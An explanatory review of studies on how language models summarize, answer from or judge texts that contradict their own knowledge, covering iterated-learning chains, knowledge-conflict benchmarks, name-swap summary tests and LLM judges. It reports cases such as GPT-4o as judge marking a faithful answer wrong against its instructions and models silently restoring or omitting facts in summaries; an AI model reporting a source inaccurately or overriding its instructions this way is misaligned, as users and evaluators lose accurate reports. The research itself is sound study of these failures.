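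Cui and Yu tested this by varying the starting point. Once a chain has reached the prior, its results should no longer depend on where it began, but a model that repeats proportions will end at all heads 70% of the time if it starts from seven heads in ten. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, behaved in this second way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero. In the lifespan task, every model reached a similar distribution wherever it began. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so either explanation could account for its coin result.

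All these models were set to pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but that doesn't make them samplers in the theorem's sense. A model that gives the answer "70" a probability of 99% will write "70" almost every time, however uncertain a Bayesian reasoner should be.

Even if a chain ends at the same place from every start, its readers may not be sampling. Maximizing readers of the salt notes also do this at 5% misreading, but they end at 50/50, not at the prior. So the test can show that a chain hasn't measured a prior, but it can't confirm that it has.

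### When models amplify a bias

Ren, Guo and colleagues argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that language models act as maximizers, meaning that a model in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and then writes text that fits it. On their account, a small initial preference grows with each generation until one hypothesis takes over. That can't be true in general, since the maximizing readers at 5% misreading never settle. It better describes chains in which messages are noisy or leave something open.

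In the researchers' main experiment, a model saw examples of which objects switched on a light, inferred a rule, and wrote new examples from which the next copy of the model inferred its own rule. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The true rule left the screen's effect undetermined, but the models increasingly inferred that it was "off". When the rest of the rule gave weak evidence, this happened almost every time at five of the six hint strengths tested. Stronger evidence made it rarer.

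The same growth occurred in a preference that has nothing to do with belief. A model invented acronyms in batches, using each batch as examples for the next. When the first 20 examples included four common words, the final share of common words was about 94%; with only two, it was 44%. The model presumably has no opinion about whether acronyms should be words, but it writes common words more readily. A chain will amplify that kind of habit just as it will amplify a belief about salt.

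In the basic chain, each copy of the model saw only the previous copy's examples. In a variation that bears directly on summaries, a program checked each new rule against the original eight examples, and the model revised the rule. With Claude 3 Haiku, the final rule explained 7.5 of the eight examples on average, up from 6.4 without the check. With one version of GPT-3.5, the average rose from 4.8 to 7.7. Yet the check didn't make "screen off" less common in any of the four models tested, because the original examples were compatible with it. Checking against the original examples corrected mistakes about them, but the models' priors still determined what the examples left open.

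Chains of retrained models don't always move steadily in one direction. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two small open models for ten generations, using text from the previous generation each time. They started each generation from the same original model, so every generation had the same prior, as the theorem requires. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose for three generations, to 0.47, and then fell to 0.31. Keeping only the passages that scored best on tests such as question answering prevented the fall, but keeping a random selection of the same size didn't. Selecting text for its usefulness to a reader can evidently counteract drift toward the prior, though the study concerns training, not summarization.

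### What the theory implies for a single summary

Most summaries involve only one step, so the calculation for one step applies to them directly, while the theorem about long chains does not. When readers sample, "more strokes" is lost in a step 35.5% of the time and "fewer strokes" 3.9% of the time, a ratio of nine to one. Their prior probabilities differ by the same factor, and the ratio of losses stays the same at any misreading rate. Both losses become much rarer as reading improves, falling to about 1% and 0.1% with one misreading in a thousand.

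In a matched comparison by Zahraei and colleagues, a small open model was unfaithful about 1.7 times as often to documents it disagreed with as to those it agreed with. A sampling reader would produce that ratio if its prior for the claims it believed were only 63%, which is far too low when the documents it disagrees with assert that the Sun orbits the Earth. This suggests that the model was mostly not weighing each claim against its beliefs, though the check is rough because the failures include hedges and refusals as well as reversals.

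A model asked for a summary has no reason to let its beliefs about salt affect what it writes. The readers of the notes want to know what the trial found, and a note is only evidence about that. The model has to report what the document says, and the document is in its prompt. Someone can be sure that cutting salt prevents strokes and equally sure that this report concludes the opposite. The theory predicts almost no drift if the model reads the document accurately and reports only what it says, however strong the model's beliefs about salt.

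Drift in a single summary must therefore have another cause. The model may lose track of a sentence in a long report, which has the same effect as bad handwriting. The report may be ambiguous, so the model relies on its prior to interpret it, as in the screen example. Or the model may start judging what is true and treat a surprising result as a probable error.

This last case breaks the theorem's assumption that learners know how reliable the messages are. Suppose the handwriting is perfect but readers still believe that they misread one note in twenty. They doubt "more strokes" for no reason, and they almost never turn "fewer" into "more" by accident. A reader passes on the surprising finding with probability 0.68, slightly higher than before, but its long-run probability is about 0.02 instead of 0.10, so the chain ends up favoring the expected finding more strongly than the readers' own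 prior does.

Chains of summaries break other assumptions of the theorem. It requires every learner to have the same prior, but a chain may include models from different companies, or one model with different instructions. It also assumes the same kind of message at every step, while summaries of summaries usually get shorter. Once one summary omits the stroke result, all later ones may omit it too. The two-claim example doesn't include this third outcome, so researchers have to count missing findings separately from reversed ones.

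## Question answering when the text contradicts the model's knowledge

Most experiments that test whether a model's beliefs affect how it reports a text use questions instead of summaries, because short answers are easier to score. Researchers first ask the model a question with no text, to find out what it already believes. They then add a text that supports a different answer and ask again.

When a model is asked, without any text, whom the United States fought in the First World War, it answers "Germany". Researchers then find a passage containing that answer and change the name, so that it reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". If the model is given this passage and answers "Taiwan", it has followed the text, whereas "Germany" means it has relied on its training, and any other country is an ordinary mistake.

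Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used this example and scored models with a memorization ratio:

original answers / (original answers + altered answers)

If a model gives the altered answer to 60 of 100 questions, the original answer to 20 and something else to 20, its ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio excludes the last 20 because those answers come from neither the text nor the model's memory of the original, but such answers can be common. One model answered "the oiled bird" when given a text in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile".

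### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, an early Google model, after training it to answer questions from passages. A version trained on general questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions up to 75%. Much of this was memorization of answers from the training data. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% for questions the model had seen in training, but only 1.5% for new questions whose answers had never appeared there.

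Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They asked eight models, including GPT-4, for an answer and supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentioned its royal palace and the French government's website. When models were given only two such passages, their memorization ratios on factual questions ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. This ratio is the share of answers that matched the model's original answer, out of those that matched either the original or the passages' answer.

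Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models often kept their own answers. One altered passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The monument points to the original answer, so the passage contains evidence against "London". A clumsy swap like this therefore tests how a model handles text that contradicts itself. The fluent passages contradicted only the model's knowledge, but they also gave more reasons for their claims, so coherence may not explain the whole difference.

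*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) found a smaller gap. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the text's answer a higher probability than its own for 88% of name-swapped passages and 98% of fluent ones. The two sets used different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

### Implausible values and confident beliefs

A fluent text can also contain a value that is hard to believe. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. It answered 20 mg with no text, and 30 mg when given the reference text, which stated that dose. When the researchers changed the dose in the text to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but it went back to 20 mg when they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg.

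GPT-4o handled names similarly. It accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya". When asked what year a congressman became a committee chairman, it answered 1977, while the text gave 1987 and the model's prior knowledge gave 1975. A Bayesian reader averaging the two dates would also give a year in between, but a single case could be chance.

Models generally followed the text less often as the altered value moved further from what they expected. They also followed it less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave its own answer before seeing the text, so they could check this only for models whose word probabilities were available. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the rate of following the text by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

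Both models followed the text more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When GPT-4o was wrong and the text was right, it followed the text 90% of the time and kept its own answer only 4% of the time. When GPT-4o was right and the text was wrong, it followed the text 61% of the time. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, also followed correct texts 90% of the time, but followed wrong ones only 31% of the time. Lower confidence in their wrong answers may explain part of this gap. A prior also covers a range of plausible answers, so a reader who expects 20 mg can find 30 or 45 believable and still take 300 for a misprint.

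The question was about the safe dose, so ignoring "300 mg" was the right response. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the text more when they told it to adhere strictly to the text than when they invited it to use its own judgment.

### What the task requires

*Task Matters* varies the task while keeping the model's knowledge fixed. For each question, the researchers identified the answer a model believed and prepared three passages: one that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, a model might believe that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

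In the copying task, the model had to quote the sentence that answered the question. In the answering task, it had to choose among four options using only the passage, though the options might be worded differently from the passage. The scores below are percentages, and the copying scores measure word overlap with an accepted sentence.

| Model | Copying: agrees | Copying: plausible conflict | Copying: implausible conflict | Answering: agrees | Answering: plausible conflict | Answering: implausible conflict |
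|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Models copied passages nearly as well or better when the text contradicted their knowledge. Every model copied the implausible passages best, perhaps because the strange sentence stood out. In the answering task, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on those that agreed with its knowledge.

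Some of that drop isn't due to models favoring their own knowledge over the text. When a passage agrees with what a model knows, the model can answer correctly without reading it, but that knowledge doesn't help when the passage contradicts it. The scores also don't show how often the wrong choice matched the model's own belief. The pattern reversed for one model, Mistral-7B, which scored 57.5% on plausible contradictions and 44.8% on agreeing passages in a side experiment on how forcefully to word the instruction.

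The text could also override the model's knowledge when it shouldn't. In another task, the researchers told models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when it contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when it contradicted it plausibly.

### When the text wins

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. If a model sees only a document, the document's quality should matter most. If the model has already committed to an answer, its certainty should matter most. If the instruction names the source to use, the instruction should outweigh both.

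The first test used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each model was given one false sentence, such as "The director of *Breaking Bad* is John Farrow", followed by the question. In the second test, the model first gave its own answer, then received the same false sentence with a notice that a new source disagreed. In the third test, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often models gave the false answer. "Obscure" questions are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third with the most.

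| Model | False sentence alone: obscure | False sentence alone: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

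When told to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time. When given only the false sentence, without that instruction, only Llama often stuck to famous facts. Some of the sentences it rejected were absurd, such as one that said an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

Fame mattered much more once a model had given its own answer. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40%, depending on the model, though the evidence for Gemini was weak. DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. The notice that a new source disagreed may also have prompted the models to judge which answer was right, so the effect may not come from the earlier answer alone.

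Augenstein reports that facts that change over time or that people dispute were the hardest to override with a text, and that these traits were a better predictor than popularity of whether a model would follow the text. Jeripity Venkata tested a related measure, how often editors had revised the subject's entry in the public database Wikidata, and found that it had no predictive value. But most of those questions were about settled facts, and a disputed medical claim is closer to the facts Augenstein describes.

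The two newer studies seem to disagree about models told to use only the text. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the models complied almost perfectly, while in *Task Matters* they did much worse when the passage contradicted their knowledge. This is probably because Jeripity Venkata's test used sentences such as "The director of *Breaking Bad* is John Farrow", which contain the answer in almost the same words as the question, so answering was close to copying. Conflict barely affected copying in *Task Matters* either, but its question-answering task used longer passages and options that might need some interpretation.

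Long medical documents leave even more room for interpretation. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) paired 81 health questions with 1,840 real documents, averaging 2,347 words, and told models to answer yes or no from the document. GPT-4o gave the true answer 97.5% of the time when the document supported it, and 64.5% of the time when the document supported the false answer. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave the true answer 42.3% of the time when the document supported the false one.

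GPT-4o was clearly using the documents. It was right 77.5% of the time with no document, so the correct documents fixed most of its errors, while the incorrect ones misled it much less often. As in *ClashEval*, it accepted corrections more readily than falsehoods. But nobody had matched the documents in each pair for clarity, and a misleading health page may also be vaguer or contain some correct information, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to GPT-4o's beliefs.

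### From answers to summaries

Summarizing needs no outside knowledge, and asking for a summary is similar to telling the model to use only the document. These experiments therefore give reason to expect little drift when a short report states its finding clearly. But summarizing is usually closer to the answering task than to copying, because the model has to interpret and reword the source.

A user may also have asked the model about salt before pasting in the contrary trial, so that the model has already given its own view, as in Jeripity Venkata's second test. This changed the answers in that test, but none of these studies shows whether it would change a summary.

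The source may contain both answers. A report of the contrary salt trial, for example, would probably mention earlier trials that found the opposite. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 chose its own answer 8.9% of the time when both passages opposed it, but over 60% of the time when there was one passage on each side. It still chose its own answer half the time when two passages opposed it and one supported it. When the passages were evenly split, ChatGPT chose its own answer only 43% of the time. *Task Matters* also cites a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, which used real documents and found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

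When Xie and colleagues cut the passage that contradicted ChatGPT's knowledge down to just its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A summary that reduces a surprising result to one line could make the next model less likely to use it, although this experiment tested competing passages, not summaries.

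Question answering also differs from summarizing because the question tells the model which fact matters, while a summarizer has to choose. Models may choose badly even when the instructions ask for both sides. In one *Task Matters* test, four small open models were given two passages that plausibly contradicted each other and had to select every answer the passages supported. They selected exactly the right pair at most 1.3% of the time. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged them to pick just one answer.

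Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found a similar imbalance in summaries. They gave models several passages that disagreed and estimated how much each one contributed to the summary. When the passages concerned different people or things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of the content of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-OSS-20B drew unevenly on passages with opposing viewpoints, even though the passages supported 92.5% of the claims in its summaries. These imbalances reflected the order of the passages rather than the models' prior beliefs. But a preference for expected findings could skew a summary in the same way, by omitting a surprising result even though every sentence is faithful to the source.

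The same conflict arises when an LLM judge scores such summaries. In *Task Matters*, a model had to say whether a toothache can be treated at home, using a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. It correctly gave the passage's answer, yes, and repeated the advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions were to ignore whether the content was true. A judge like this would give a low score to a faithful summary of a false text, and might prefer a summary that corrected the text's errors.

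## Summaries and rewrites of texts with altered facts

Two 2026 studies of how models write up false information, rather than answer questions about it, seem to have conflicting results. Li and colleagues, who used the Confucius essay as their example, found that models' summaries often restored true names that the researchers had removed. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues found that nine models put false data into sentences almost as accurately as true data.

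### Swapping names in Wikipedia texts

Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced the people, places and other named things in them, using two methods.

One method relies on BERT's embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. The researchers took a name's embedding, *v*, and added random noise:

new point = *v* + α × noise

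They then replaced the name with the word in BERT's vocabulary whose embedding was closest to the new point. With α at its usual value of 0.1, "Einstein" might become "Bohr", another physicist. The new word may not fit the sentence, because the procedure doesn't check that a person is replaced with another person, and it replaces even a long name with a single word.

For the other method, they asked GPT-4o for a replacement of the same type and about the same length that wasn't a synonym, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein". These swaps should read more naturally.

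Eight models then summarized the altered texts, given only the instruction "Summarize the given text". A program searched each summary for the altered name and the original one. The table illustrates the four possible outcomes with a text that calls Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain. It also gives the share of all swapped names that had each outcome in GPT-4o's summaries.

| Names in the summary | Example | Nearest-word swaps | Same-type swaps |
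|---|---|---|---|
| Altered name only | Kilimanjaro is the world's highest mountain. | 10.66% | 18.71% |
| Original name only | Everest is the world's highest mountain. | 5.35% | 2.11% |
| Both names | Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the world's highest mountain. | 0.65% | 0.86% |
| Neither name | The text describes the world's highest mountain. | 83.34% | 78.32% |

Li and colleagues use the term "harmful factuality" for summaries that contain only the original name. A random slip would hardly ever produce the exact name the researchers had removed, so these summaries show a change back toward the original text, whereas ordinary error counts don't show the direction of a change.

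Summaries that contain both names are harder to interpret. Some openly correct the text, like the Everest sentence. Others merge separate facts. In one of the researchers' examples, the text says that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in a film and that Brad Pitt won an award that year, and the summary says both men were in the film. The program can also miss a name, and might record that neither appeared if the altered text had "US" and the summary had "American".

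### How often a mentioned name reverts

A rate of 5.35% sounds low, but most names never made it into the summary in any form. Among the names that did appear, altered or original, GPT-4o restored only the original in 5.35 / (10.66 + 5.35 + 0.65), or 32% of cases. For same-type swaps the figure is 10%. The same calculation for the other models gives the following rates:

| Model | Nearest-word: of all names | Nearest-word: of names mentioned | Same-type: of all names | Same-type: of names mentioned |
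|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Llama 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models restore true names more often. For nearest-word swaps, correcting for omitted names strengthens that conclusion within the Llama family, because the smallest Llama model mentioned more names than the largest but restored fewer of them. The correction widens the gap between the two from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold. With same-type swaps, the three Llama models barely differ. The model with the highest restoration rates is o4-mini, a small model that reasons before answering. Larger models know more true names to restore, but size alone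 doesn't predict how often they restore them.

The kind of swap also mattered. Every model restored more names after nearest-word swaps, which fits the *ClashEval* result that models reject a value more often the further it lies from what they expect. But adding noise to the swap hardly raised the rate, although that result would suggest a larger increase. When the researchers raised α from 0.1 to 0.3, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 5.88% to 6.25%, a difference that chance could explain, and GPT-4o's stayed about the same.

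The effect of position in the text also looks different after the correction. With nearest-word swaps, GPT-4o restored 11.81% of names in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models give early words more weight, or because Wikipedia articles put their main information first.

| Part of the text | Names mentioned | Restored, of all names | Restored, of names mentioned |
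|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 29% | 11.8% | 41% |
| Middle half | 7% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Last quarter | 5% | 1.0% | 21% |

Summaries mention early names more often, and accounting for this reduces a twelvefold difference to a twofold one. Repeated names may explain the rest. In a check with same-type swaps, the researchers excluded names that occurred more than once, which removed 46% of the names in the first quarter and none in the last. Of the remaining names that GPT-4o mentioned, it restored 7.4% of those in the first quarter, 8.5% in the middle and 6.8% at the end.

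Li and colleagues do not make clear whether they replaced every mention of a repeated name or only the first. If they replaced only the first, GPT-4o could have copied the true name from later in the text, which would not be drift.

### Clues left in the text

Even when a name has been completely removed from a text, a model can infer it from the remaining details. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, showed this with BART and PEGASUS, two summarizers from before the chatbot era. In a BBC article about a Canadian woman's arrest, they changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland, but the article still mentioned the town of Kars and President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. BART's summary said that the woman had insulted "the president of Turkey".

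BART needed some stored knowledge to connect Erdogan with Turkey. But the altered article contradicted itself, like the passage that made London the US capital. Rates measured with swapped names may therefore overstate how often a model would override a coherent report, such as the one on the contrary salt trial.

Song and colleagues also found that the style of summary mattered. They measured how much less probability a summarizer gave to the right name in an altered article than in the original. For PEGASUS, the drop was 0.55 to 0.63 when trained on the BBC's one-sentence summaries and 0.24 to 0.30 when trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which stay closer to the article's wording. The copying task in *Task Matters* gave a similar result with newer models. Contradictions do little harm when a model can reuse the source's words.

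Faithfulness scores on normal articles were a poor guide to how faithful summaries of altered articles would be. Three methods made summaries of normal articles more faithful, but only one of them clearly helped with altered articles.

### Putting false data into sentences

Kochelka and colleagues used data instead of articles. Each item was a set of one to nine facts, such as "Slovakia | number of ministries | 15", drawn from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. They made a counterfactual version of each set by substituting other real names and values of the same type, and a fictional version by substituting invented ones. They had the original and both altered versions of 912 sets.

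Nine open-weight models turned the sets into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers. The models had to include every fact, add nothing and preserve every date and number. Another model, Kimi K3, then scored the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
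| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual data lowered the models' scores by a small amount, 0.049 points on average. Fictional data lowered them by 0.030 points, even though a model has no stored facts about an invented person, so conflict with stored facts doesn't explain the whole drop. Part of it may arise because unusual combinations of names and relations are harder to put into a sentence.

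The results for the small models support the same conclusion. The researchers asked every model to label each set as factual, fictional or counterfactual, and the small models were right 33% to 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Yet they had the largest penalty, which disbelief in the counterfactual sets can hardly explain.

Models clearly overrode the data in some cases, but too rarely to move the average much. When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born.

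### When the bias belongs to the judge

Kochelka and colleagues had first used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Its scores for the same outputs gave a counterfactual penalty of 0.177, more than three times the figure from Kimi's scores.

A judge can create such a penalty by itself. Suppose a model writes up every fact perfectly, true or false. The judge gives every sentence about a true fact a 5, but takes two points off one in ten of the sentences about false facts because they look wrong. The false facts then average 4.8, and the model appears to have a penalty of 0.2 though it made no errors. The measured penalty is the model's real penalty plus any difference in how strictly the judge scores the two kinds of sentence.

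To choose between judges, the researchers scored 540 outputs themselves without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. They repeatedly adjusted DeepSeek's instructions until its scores came closer to their own, then scored another 108 outputs that they hadn't used for the adjustment. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

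DeepSeek scored 0.555 on the 540 outputs but 0.350 on the new ones, so its instructions had probably become too specific to the examples used for tuning. Kimi scored 0.712 on the 540 outputs and 0.711 on the new ones. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 0.776 and 0.755, but using it on more than 100,000 outputs would have cost too much.

DeepSeek's overall agreement with the researchers gave little sign of the problem. On the tuning sample, 81% of its scores were within one point of theirs, but one point is about twenty times the effect found with Kimi.

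Kimi's scores were also biased towards factual data. On the 648 outputs that people had scored, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual data and 0.16 for counterfactual data. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times the 0.049 penalty, so the judge's bias could account for the whole penalty. But one number shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because the researchers deliberately chose many flawed outputs for human scoring. Most outputs in the full set were nearly perfect, which left less room for a judge to score them too high.

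DeepSeek's harshness may come from trouble checking odd sentences rather than from disbelief. When the researchers asked it to classify the sentences, it labelled 45% of the counterfactual ones factual. Those it correctly labelled counterfactual scored only slightly lower than those it labelled factual. When the researchers told it which data were counterfactual, its scores for those rose by 0.25 points, but its scores overall agreed less well with the human ones.

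Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, isolated the effect of a judge's knowledge more directly. They gave 13 judge models a question, an official answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the official one. They then changed the official answer. For a question about a goalkeeper, they might replace "Gianluigi Buffon" with another goalkeeper, "Jens Lehmann", or with a random person unconnected to football. Each judge graded one candidate that matched the new official answer and one that matched the old one.

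On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the official answer was replaced with a random one, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when the replacement was plausible. Most of these errors came from judges rejecting candidate answers that matched the replacement. When Lee and colleagues instead replaced the official answer with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, accuracy hardly changed. This shows that the judges could do the task but often made errors when the official answer conflicted with their own.

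Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't reliably help. On the science questions, it reduced the loss of accuracy for plausible replacements but increased it for random ones. GPT-5, a stronger model, did much better, and its accuracy on random replacements fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. *Task Matters* warns that more capable models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 was easily swayed by contradictions when it answered questions. The paper didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, so the GPT-5 result is better evidence, although it covers question answering and not summaries.

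In principle, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that human raters often accept a summary when most of its sentences are right. They checked 78 of the sentences that five LLM judges had all objected to in summaries people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A summary of the salt trial with five accurate sentences about its method and one reversed finding could pass in the same way, and a judge trained to imitate human labels would learn to accept it. Kochelka and colleagues' outputs were only a sentence or two long, so an error in them would be harder to overlook.

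### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement arises because one study reports errors as a percentage of names and the other as a fraction of a point, which can make similar error rates look very different. Kimi was instructed to take off one point for a single wrong value, so one extra wrong value in about every 20 outputs would produce an average penalty of 0.049. In nearest-word swaps, GPT-4o restored the original name for about one in 19 names.

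The largest models still show a real difference, though their penalty was only about 0.02. Kimi found a wrong name or value in 0.7% of their outputs when they took their data to be counterfactual, compared with 0.6% when they took it to be true. GPT-4o's rates in Li and colleagues' tests were far higher.

Another possible explanation, though probably not the main one, is that the Czech and Slovak questions covered more obscure facts than Wikipedia texts, which are full of people and places that every large model knows. Even the best model labelled only 54% of the Czech and Slovak sets correctly, so the models often had no firm belief about the facts. But if obscurity were the main reason, the penalty should have been large whenever a model recognized that the data were false. The large models averaged 4.92 on sets they labelled counterfactual and 4.94 on sets they labelled factual, and the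 medium-sized models scored higher on the sets they labelled counterfactual. Models therefore don't appear to change a claim just because they recognize that it is false.

The tasks also differed in how much the models could leave out. Kochelka and colleagues required every fact to appear, but a summarizer can choose which names to mention. If it tends to omit the strange ones, restored names will make up a larger share of those that remain. The 32% rate for GPT-4o could therefore be higher than it would be if the model had to mention every name.

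Li and colleagues tested an intermediate case by asking models to rephrase each text while preserving its meaning. Of the names it mentioned, GPT-4o restored 20% after nearest-word swaps, compared with 32% in summaries, and 4% after same-type swaps, compared with 10%. With nearest-word swaps, the effect of position also disappeared, with rates of 22%, 24% and 21% for the beginning, middle and end of the text. This supports the idea that choosing what to mention contributes to the higher rates in summaries. However, when rephrasing, GPT-4o omitted 44% of names in the main test of same-type swaps but only about 6% in each of the separate tests for the three parts of the text. Those tests must have differed in some way that Li and colleagues don't explain.

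The two studies also gave their models different instructions. Li and colleagues simply asked for a summary, and telling the models to use only the text roughly halved the restorations by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after nearest-word swaps. Kochelka and colleagues started with strict rules, and adding a paragraph that told the models to treat every fact as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012 points. The original rules may have already prevented most of the changes that an instruction can prevent.

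### Measuring what a summary leaves out

GPT-4o's summaries mentioned neither version of a name about four times out of five. A model could omit a name to save space or because the name looks wrong, and the totals don't show which reason applied.

One of Li and colleagues' tests gives weak evidence that both occur. They replaced names that a model had included in its summary of the original text, since these were likely to be important. GPT-4o's summaries of the altered texts omitted both the original name and its replacement in 31% of cases after same-type swaps and 53% after nearest-word swaps. Some of these names would have been left out anyway, because summaries of the same text vary in what they include. The higher rate after nearest-word swaps suggests that models omit a replacement more often when it fits badly. Counting how often new summaries of the unaltered texts omit the same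 names would show how many omissions the swaps caused.

Omissions are difficult to detect even when a researcher knows what to look for because, unlike false claims, they leave nothing in the summary to check against the source. Searching for exact words doesn't solve this, because a summary can paraphrase a fact.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes testing whether a summary contains a fact by altering the source instead of searching the summary. The method measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, then changes one fact in the source and measures the probability of the same summary again. The probability should fall if the summary contains that fact, because the summary now fits the source less well, and should change little if the summary omits it.

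For a summary *S* of *T* words and a source *X*, the method takes the average log probability per word:

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(word *t* | *X*, earlier words of *S*)

The effect of changing the fact is then

Δ = ℓ(*S* | original source) − ℓ(*S* | altered source)

Suppose someone changes "more strokes" to "fewer strokes" in the report of the contrary salt trial. The summary "A five-year trial confirmed that cutting salt raises the risk of stroke" should become much less probable, so Δ is large. The summary that says only that the trial followed 3,000 adults should stay about as probable, so Δ is near zero. A summary that reversed the finding should become more probable, so Δ is negative. In principle the method could therefore distinguish omissions from reversals, but Karkehabadi and colleagues tested only omissions.

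The researchers built 80 pairs of summaries from meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary stated a particular fact and the other left it out or made it vague. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". They changed the fact in the source to up to three alternatives, such as "two thirds" or "one half", and averaged the effects.

The researchers scored the method by how often it rated a randomly chosen summary without its fact as more likely to have an omission than a randomly chosen summary with its fact. Guessing would score 50%. With four open models computing the probabilities, the method scored between 76% and 83%. The best method that examined only the text scored 64%. When they changed a fact from another pair, the score fell to about 54%, so the method was responding to the particular fact, not to just any change.

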